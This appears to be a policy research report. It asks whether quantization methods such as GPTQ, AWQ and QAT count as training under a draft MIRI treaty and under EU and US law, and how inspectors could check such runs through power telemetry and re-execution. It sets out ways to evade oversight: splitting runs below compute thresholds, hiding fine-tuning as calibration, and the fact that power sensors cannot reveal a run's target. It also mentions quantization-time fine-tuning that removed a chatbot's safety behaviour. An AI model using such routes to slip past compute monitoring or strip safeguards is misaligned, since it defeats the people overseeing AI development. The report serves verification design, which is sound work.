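The most detailed draft treaty would probably class GPTQ and AWQ as training, but it would allow runs that small without approval. Quantization-aware training (QAT) clearly counts as training under the draft, and could need approval for a large model. In European and US rules, the classification mostly doesn't matter, because those rules depend on how much computation went into a model or on what the model can do.

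### The definitions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large hyperparameter searches that update parameters, and self-play. The list begins with "including", so other processes can qualify too. Article II of a sister version of the treaty, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same definition.

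Scher and colleagues describe parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", with weights and biases as examples. A grid's step size and a static activation scale also fit that description, because both help determine the numbers that each layer passes on. A calibration run that leaves every weight unchanged, as NVIDIA's tool reportedly does, could therefore still change parameters in this sense.

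"Optimizes" is narrower because it suggests choosing values to minimize or maximize some quantity, rather than just changing them. "Search" and "learning" are the vaguest terms, and the draft defines neither.

The draft treaty defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, or any training of a model that existed before the treaty. So if quantizing a finished model counts as a training run, it is a post-training run, which has a lower limit than pre-training. The name "post-training quantization" doesn't affect this, because post-training in the treaty is a kind of training.

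### Six methods under the definition

| Method | Does it optimise parameters? | How? | Training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Only trivially | Fixed formula | No |
| SmoothQuant, α fixed in advance | No | Fixed formula | Probably not |
| SmoothQuant, α chosen by trial | Yes | Search over a few values | Arguably |
| AWQ | Yes | Search over 20 values per layer | Probably |
| GPTQ | Yes | Regression on calibration data | Probably |
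| AdaRound | Yes | Gradient descent | Yes |
| QAT | Yes | Gradient descent | Yes |

Round-to-nearest minimises the change to each weight, but it only takes a division and a rounding, so calling it a search would stretch the word. Other data-free methods are less clear. In the earlier NVFP4 example, a program kept the better of two scales, which is a very small search for the best parameters. EasyQuant chooses its grid by gradient descent, so the definition covers it even though it uses no text.

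Xiao and colleagues chose SmoothQuant's α by trying several values, which is a search. A developer who sets α to 0.5 in advance does no search. Both methods can produce the same α and the same weights, so if any search counted as training, two developers could release identical files when only one of them had done a training run. The draft's list includes only "large-scale" hyperparameter searches, which suggests that Scher and colleagues weren't thinking of trying a few values for one parameter.

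AWQ chooses one of 20 exponents for each layer. This is a search in the ordinary sense, and the chosen exponent determines how the weights round.

GPTQ takes no gradient steps, so it would count as training only if it qualified as one of the "other search/learning methods". It qualifies under the textbook statistical definition of learning. GPTQ just solves an equation, but so does ordinary linear regression, which machine learning textbooks usually cover first.

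AdaRound is easier to classify. It uses gradient descent only to decide which way each weight rounds, but it would still count as training because the definition has no exception for small changes. QAT qualifies both as a gradient method and as fine-tuning. For a model like DeepSeek-V4, which learned new skills and adapted to the 4-bit grid in the same updates, the whole stage would count, so there would be no need to separate the two.

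One could reasonably argue that the draft treaty's definition of training excludes AWQ and GPTQ. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states interpret a treaty's terms in context and in light of its object and purpose. This treaty's purpose is to stop progress towards superintelligence while people keep using existing AI, and quantization mostly makes existing AI cheaper to use. The draft's examples are also all ways to give a model new abilities. However, Scher and colleagues chose broad language on purpose. In their notes on the definition of AI, they worry that a narrow definition would encourage researchers to develop methods that technically fall outside it. A final treaty should say explicitly whether these methods count as training, because two governments could read the current wording differently in good faith.

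The draft's exclusion for prompting doesn't settle whether these methods are training. It is part of the definition of a different term, "methods used to create frontier models", which leaves out methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model". The draft has no rule that every method that does change parameters is training, and such a rule would make plain rounding a training run.

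Research on quantization could face tighter rules than quantization itself. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if they would increase the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Better quantization makes models more efficient to use, so under this version a treaty body could monitor or ban a lab's work on a successor to GPTQ, even though the lab could run GPTQ itself freely. Scher and colleagues' narrower version covers training methods that would significantly raise a general-purpose model's capabilities or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop one. Most quantization research does neither, although research on training models in 4 bits might.

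### How much computation each method uses

The draft's obligations depend on the size of the run:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight or approval |
| Above 10^22 | Report in advance, with code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* gives the same limits. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It does too, but it allows a run to go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

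Low precision doesn't reduce the count, because the draft uses the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. A million 4-bit operations therefore still count as a million.

GPTQ is far below all of these limits. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in 4.2 hours on one A100, which can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. If the chip had run at full speed the whole time, the total would be

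4.2 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10^12 ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about 2,000 times below the monitoring threshold and 20,000 times below the ban on post-training.

The real figure is probably more than ten times lower. GPTQ passes its 262,144 tokens through each block twice, which takes about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP for a model of this size. Adding up the products of the inputs takes nearly as much again, and the rest of the algorithm takes little compute by comparison, so the total is around 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. To reach 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to calibrate on more than 7 billion tokens.

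For QAT, the earlier figures for a training step give

FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

Distillation needs about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, since the original model also has to process the text. The table applies these rules to several runs. For the two runs where only the time is known, the compute figure is an upper limit, based on an A100 running at full speed.

| Run | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 |
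|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 175 billion weights, 4.2 hours | at most 4.7 × 10^18 | 2,000 times below |
| EfficientQAT, 70 billion weights, 41 hours | at most 4.6 × 10^19 | 200 times below |
| NVIDIA's distillation, 49 billion weights, 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 85 times below |
| QAT, 8 billion weights, 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^20 | 20 times below |
| QAT, 8 billion weights, 30 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | 7 times below |
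| QAT, 70 billion weights, 30 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 times above |

The last row is an extrapolation. Meta's researchers found that further QAT at 2 bits and below stopped helping after roughly 30 billion tokens, but they worked with much smaller models. A model with 70 billion weights might need more tokens or fewer. If 30 billion tokens is right, QAT crosses the monitoring threshold at about 56 billion weights. At 3 or 4 bits, where 10 billion tokens were enough, it crosses at about 167 billion weights.

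The threshold for the post-training ban is harder to reach, since a model would need about 560 billion weights to reach it with 30 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models can be even larger and stay below it, because only the weights that run for each token count toward it.

A developer planning the 70-billion-weight run would have to submit the training code and data and get written approval from both countries' inspectors. The run could use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Under the draft, unauthorised development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", even if the developer was only trying to shrink a model to 2 bits per weight.

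Smaller runs wouldn't need monitored hardware, because a cluster equivalent to 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs could stay outside the declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At the same speed, the first QAT run in the table would take about 8 hours, and GPTQ would take at most about 5 minutes.

These margins depend on thresholds that can change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the treaty's technical body lowered the monitoring threshold at that rate, the threshold would fall to the level of the first QAT run in under three years and to GPTQ's upper limit in about seven. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow that trend, so the threshold might never need to fall so far. But it could also start much lower. An 8-billion-weight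 model trained on 30 billion tokens would exceed 10^21 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the proposals mentioned earlier.

The definition also leaves open when several runs count as one. A developer could split the 70-billion-weight run into two runs of 15 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP each, keeping both below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues restrict research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds, but stopping and restarting a run requires almost no research. A rule that added up all the training applied to the same model would close this gap.

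### European and US rules

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, it does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the Act's top category, models with "systemic risk".

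GPTQ is far below the one-third threshold. For QAT, the number of weights appears in both estimates and cancels out, so only the tokens matter. If a model learned from a trillion tokens, 10 billion tokens of QAT would add 1%. But the share can be much larger under the Apple formula described earlier. For a 4-bit model with a billion weights and a total of 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a best QAT share of 28%. The QAT would then use 39% as many tokens as the original training, so another company that did it would become a provider.

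The Act also describes what counts as training computation in a recital, a passage that explains the law's intent. The recital includes methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training and fine-tuning. Developers use GPTQ to quantize a model with as little loss of capability as possible, so it probably wouldn't count. QAT that trains the model to predict the next word might, especially if the developer also wanted the model to learn from the text.

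California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Even if GPTQ counts as a material modification, it adds less than one part in 20 million to that total. A quantized copy of a frontier model would be a frontier model either way, because the original training is included.

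Quantization could matter more for the law's reporting duties. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and it's unclear whether a 4-bit version qualifies. One could measure how far its outputs have moved from the original's, which depends heavily on the method. NVIDIA's distilled model stayed almost identical to the original, while the one trained to predict the next word drifted noticeably.

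The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Quantization-aware distillation fits this definition awkwardly, because the student has as many weights as the teacher and is smaller only in file size. The $5 million threshold would usually make this irrelevant. NVIDIA's 49-billion-weight run would take about 66 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed, which costs a few hundred dollars. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with agreed amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the original clause is mainly useful here as an example of wording.

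The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would mostly regulate AI systems by what they can do. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes the bill's ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions.

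Under a capability test like this, it doesn't matter whether quantization counts as training. If the original model has a banned trait, a good 4-bit copy almost certainly has it too, and possessing either would be illegal.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A quantized copy of such a model would still be an advanced system. Whether making the copy counts as "development" depends on how the bill or a regulator defines that word.

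According to an earlier summary, the definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. As described above, rounding can bring back information that a developer tried to make a model forget. If it also brought back a banned capability, the original model might be illegal before anyone quantized it, because plain rounding is a very easy modification.

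### Testing six simpler rules

A treaty could use a simpler test than MIRI's definition. The table applies six candidate tests to the same methods. It also includes the earlier example in which a layer learned to subtract its inputs without a backward pass, using GPTQ's solver with an outside target. Under the criterion from the previous section, a procedure is compression if it wouldn't change what the model computes when nothing is rounded. An ideal test would therefore count only the methods in the last two columns as training, marked "yes".

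| What counts as training | Round-to-nearest | SmoothQuant, AWQ, GPTQ | AdaRound | QAT, original as teacher | QAT on the next word | GPTQ's solver, outside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weight change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any backward pass | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any use of data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An external target | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
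| More than 10^22 FLOP | No | No | No | Large runs only | Large runs only | Rarely |
| Anything off an approved list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |

The weight-change rule classifies everything in the table as training, including plain rounding, but it can miss fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers often freeze a model's weights and train small extra matrices, called adapters, that work alongside them. MIRI's wording fits this case better because the adapters are also parameters.

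A rule that defines training by the backward pass classifies GPTQ correctly, but it separates AdaRound from Optimal Brain Quantization even though they have the same goal. Taken literally, it also counts computations that don't change the weights, such as using gradients to design synthetic calibration images. And it misses training without gradients. Evolution strategies, for example, make random changes to a model's weights, run the model forward to see which changes help, and move the weights in that direction. Scher and colleagues include "other search/learning methods", which covers evolution strategies but also AWQ and GPTQ.

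If any use of data counted as training, GPTQ would be training even when its calibration text is random tokens. Setting one activation range would qualify, just as 30 billion tokens of quantization-aware training would. The definition would also need to specify whether text the model generates is data. If it is, calibrating a model on its own text would be training. If it isn't, some reinforcement learning might not count as training, because the model learns from its own answers.

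The external-target rule matches the ideal answers in the table, but it is too broad for some other methods. It would count SpinQuant as training because SpinQuant trains on the true next word, even though it can't teach the model anything new. It would also count picking SmoothQuant's α by benchmark score as training. An exception for choices that leave the unrounded model's outputs unchanged would cover both cases.

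The rule also has to define the original model as the exact weights the developer started with, and treat any other model's outputs as external. Otherwise, a developer could pass off a fine-tuned copy as the original. The target is also harder to check than a weight file, because it is part of the developer's program.

A compute floor is easy to state and exempts all ordinary calibration. But it classifies runs only by how much compute they use, so it can't distinguish GPTQ from the same solver with an outside target. It would cover a large distillation run that only repairs rounding damage, while exempting small runs with serious effects. In the Q-resafe experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples during quantization made a Llama chatbot comply with most harmful requests. Exempting such runs matters less for the MIRI draft, which aims to stop large gains in capability,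 than it would for a law about misuse.

An approved list could classify every method correctly if the people who keep it understand the methods well enough. Scher and colleagues' whitelist already works this way for runs above 10^22 FLOP. But method names aren't precise enough for such a list. "Quantization-aware training" can mean distillation, as it does for Gemma 3, and "GPTQ" could describe a program with any target, so each entry would have to specify the target, the reference model and the numbers the method may adjust.

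A list also has to be updated as researchers develop new methods. G²PTQ appeared in September 2026, so a list written that summer would have left it out. Under the draft, the technical body could add it, but either the United States or China could veto the addition.

The MIRI draft combines a broad definition of training with a compute floor, which works well for quantization at the current thresholds. Calling GPTQ a training run has no practical effect if runs that small need no approval. Large distillation runs are harder to handle because the same software could train the model on something new, so exempting them completely would be risky. The draft lets the technical body give certain activities a presumption of approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The body could do this for QAT with the original model as the teacher, up to the 10^23 limit on post-training. The developer would still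 have to report the run and let inspectors see the code.

If the monitoring threshold ever fell far enough to reach ordinary calibration, the treaty would need an explicit exemption. It could read as follows:

*Converting a trained model to lower numerical precision is not a training run if the procedure would leave the model's outputs unchanged in the absence of rounding, and if it uses less than 10^20 FLOP.*

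GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant, AdaRound and SpinQuant would all qualify at their usual scale. Q-realign wouldn't, because of its safety loss. NVIDIA's 49-billion-weight distillation would narrowly exceed the compute limit, so it would need approval if it were above the new threshold. The limit is a judgement call, set at about 20 times the upper estimate for GPTQ on OPT-175B. It would cap how much training someone could hide in one run under the label of calibration, though they could still hide a small fine-tuning run.

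## Could an inspector tell a calibration run from a training run?

An inspector who watched only the hardware could probably recognise full quantization-aware training (QAT), but would likely mistake a GPTQ run for inference. A better check on GPTQ is to repeat the run, which takes a few GPU-hours if the inspector has the right files. Nobody seems to have published a test of either approach on GPTQ, so the evidence for both comes from experiments with similar jobs.

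### Four jobs on one model

The table compares four jobs on a model with about 70 billion weights. EfficientQAT is the example of post-training methods that use gradients. The GPTQ time is from Frantar and colleagues, for an OPT model with 66 billion weights. The QAT column is an estimate for a 2-bit model and assumes H100 GPUs running at half their peak speed.

| | Serving the model | GPTQ | EfficientQAT | Full QAT |
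|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | As long as people use it | 1.6 hours | 41 hours | About 7,000 GPU-hours |
| GPUs with 80 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | More than 14 |
| Gradients and optimizer state | None | None | For one block, then for the step sizes | For every weight |
| Traffic between chips | Activations | None | None | Activations and gradients |
| Text read | Users' requests | 0.26 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 30 billion tokens |
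| Weights written | None | Each weight once | One block at a time, many updates | All weights, about 120,000 times |

Full QAT needs so many GPUs mainly because it stores so much data for each weight. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the rounded weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the high-precision copy and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 GB, excluding activations. The GPUs also have to exchange gradients at every step.

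GPTQ looks like inference followed by matrix factorisation. OPT-175B has 96 Transformer blocks, each with about 1.8 billion weights, or 3.6 GB. The activations entering a block take up 6.4 GB for the whole calibration sample, and the largest Hessian takes up 9.7 GB. All of this fits on one 80 GB GPU, although serving the model at 16 bits takes five of them.

The GPU spent an average of about 2.6 minutes on each block, running forward passes, factorising the Hessian and rounding the weights. The arithmetic would take only about 20 minutes at the chip's top speed, by the earlier estimate, but the run took 4.2 hours. The chip therefore ran well below its peak most of the time, probably because rounding one column at a time is slow and some of the sums need higher precision.

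Unlike serving, GPTQ produces a new weight file. An inspector might not notice the changed weights in snapshots of the GPU's memory, because its contents change every few minutes anyway as one block replaces another. The inspector would have to compare the same layer before and after quantization.

### What power draw can show

Two 2026 studies built classifiers to recognise training from physical signals. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

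The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the program changes the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power than in the forward and backward passes. GPTQ has no optimizer update and no backward pass. The inference recordings covered forward passes over whole passages, and GPTQ processes its calibration text the same way. The non-AI jobs included matrix multiplication but not factorisation. So a classifier like this would probably label a GPTQ run as a mixture of inference and non-AI work.

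Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead read power, temperature, memory use and other measures from the GPUs' built-in sensors once a second. Across nine GPU models, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They also found that no single measure was enough to identify training. In 101 of 286 non-training configurations, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Some of these configurations ran models that were already quantized, but none of the jobs they describe was a calibration run.

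The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training recordings. In a data centre with 1,000 GPUs serving models, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms in every 30-second window if the errors were spread evenly. An inspector would need to combine many windows before acting on an alarm.

Both classifiers would probably flag AdaRound, AutoRound and EfficientQAT as training because they use backward passes. An inspector who relied on these signals would therefore, in effect, be defining training by the backward pass, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

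Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The detector was given only recordings of idling and inference, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows. But an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. The detector also flagged non-AI jobs and every window of a training run that discarded all its updates, so the model never changed.

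An undeclared GPTQ run would probably be flagged by this method, and a declared one would need its own reference recording. When Kimpson left out recordings of the model reading prompts, the detector flagged all of that work, although it was ordinary inference. References also need to cover several days, because with a short reference from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. That effort makes sense for a service that runs all year, but a developer may quantize a model only once, so recording a reference would take about as long as repeating the job.

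### How ready are these methods?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. The last column shows how each method applies to quantization.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | What it could show about a quantization run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of what each chip did | High | Under 1 year | What the developer declared |
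| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Very little |
| Reference recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | Whether the run resembles a declared job |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years | Whether the declared inputs give the declared weights |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Which operations the chip carried out |

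Limits on traffic work by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. This would hinder a training run that needs thousands of chips, but all four jobs in the earlier table fit inside one group. Even the full QAT run would take only about 55 hours there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power from outside. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper concludes that the technical layers still need substantial research, while the ones based on people could start with relatively little preparation.

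Their report covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. A thousand chips running for one month provide 720,000 GPU-hours, while quantizing OPT-175B with GPTQ took 4.2 GPU-hours. No method that adds up a data centre's computing would be precise enough to detect such a small amount.

The 2026 experiments made progress on classification, but they were small. Both current-probe studies used one GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time.

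### Repeating the run

An inspector can check an ordinary computation by repeating it and comparing the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for training a model from scratch, because two runs with different random starting weights end at different, equally valid models. GPTQ avoids this problem because it starts from a finished model. Its main random choice is which passages to use for calibration, and the developer can save those.

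An inspector would need the original weights, the calibration text, the code and the settings, including the damping and the column order. The check could go block by block:

1. Run the calibration text through the released versions of all the earlier blocks, to get the inputs to this one.
2. Compute the Hessians from those inputs.
3. Run GPTQ on the block's original weights.
4. Compare the result with the released block.

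A small discrepancy in one block doesn't carry over to the next because step 1 uses the released weights. The inspector can also check a few random blocks instead of all 96.

Even if two runs are both done honestly, their results may not match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In the earlier example with two weights of 0.4, GPTQ moved the second weight to 0.4 + 0.4 × correlation before rounding it. If one GPU computes a correlation of 0.2499 and another computes 0.2501, the weight becomes 0.49996 on the first and 0.50004 on the second, which round to 0 and 1. In a longer row, GPTQ would then adjust the remaining weights differently too.

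The forward passes should be repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results by keeping the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips the same. Different physical cards of the same model also agreed. The one exception was some code for running integer-quantized models, which added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya tested only inference, so the Hessian sums and the factorisation still need a similar test. When the hardware differs, small discrepancies can build up over a whole run, according to *Hawkeye* (2026), and *DiFR* (2025) suggests that inspectors of inference will probably need statistical comparisons instead of exact ones.

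In the closest test of re-running a quantization, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tried to reproduce eight published files made with llama.cpp, a popular program that quantizes models on ordinary processors. Using only the information on the models' web pages, they reproduced one. The pages left out a compiler setting and, for some models, which layers got which number format. With those two details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on standard PC processors.

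Calibration was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. They don't report how many weights changed within each table. They recommend that publishers supply the exact statistics, and suggest that GPTQ and AWQ may need a different kind of proof, such as secure hardware that certifies which program ran.

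For GPTQ, a developer could save the Hessians. An inspector would check that they roughly match Hessians computed from the calibration text, then use the saved copies to reproduce the weights exactly. For OPT-175B, the Hessians would take up about 1.1 TB, three times the size of the model, or half that if the developer stores each symmetric pair of entries once. If the weights still differed slightly, the inspector could compare the layer reconstruction errors of the two runs, which should be nearly equal if the developer was honest.

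AWQ should be easier to reproduce. A tiny numerical difference would rarely change which of the 20 exponents it selects, and a weight that rounds differently doesn't affect its neighbours.

Repeating a full QAT run would take as much compute as the original, so an inspector would repeat short stretches from saved checkpoints. *SciCheck* notes that a few training steps are reproducible apart from small numerical differences. If the developer in the earlier table saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, repeating each stretch would take about 59 GPU-hours, and the 120 checkpoints would fill about 100 TB.

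### Keeping the weights secret

Anyone can do this check on a model with public weights. To check a secret model, the inspector needs files that the developer may guard more closely than anything else it owns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running the check in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the result matched. Baker and colleagues list building such facilities as an unsolved problem.

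GPTQ would be a good first use for an inspector's server, because a single server is enough to check it. Checking one block requires only that block's original weights, about 1% of the model's total. But the server also needs the released versions of the earlier blocks, which is a risk if the model is secret, because a good 4-bit copy is nearly as valuable as the original. The calibration text is less of a problem, since developers can usually use public web pages with little loss.

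### The target doesn't show up in the power draw

Physical signals such as power draw depend on how a program computes, and two programs can do almost the same arithmetic with different targets. For example, the earlier program that taught a layer to subtract its inputs used GPTQ's solver, so its power draw would look much like ordinary GPTQ's.

The same applies to QAT. A power meter might detect the extra arithmetic that distillation needs, but it couldn't show whether the teacher was the original model or a stronger one.

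An inspector who re-runs the job can settle this by reading the code to see what the program is written to match. Without the code, the inspector could compare the two models' predictions on new text, which clearly separated distillation from next-word training in NVIDIA's experiment. That comparison measures how much the model changed, not what the developer intended. Interviews with the engineers may be more useful than any sensor for learning the intent, though Baker and colleagues caution that interviews depend on how well people can lie.
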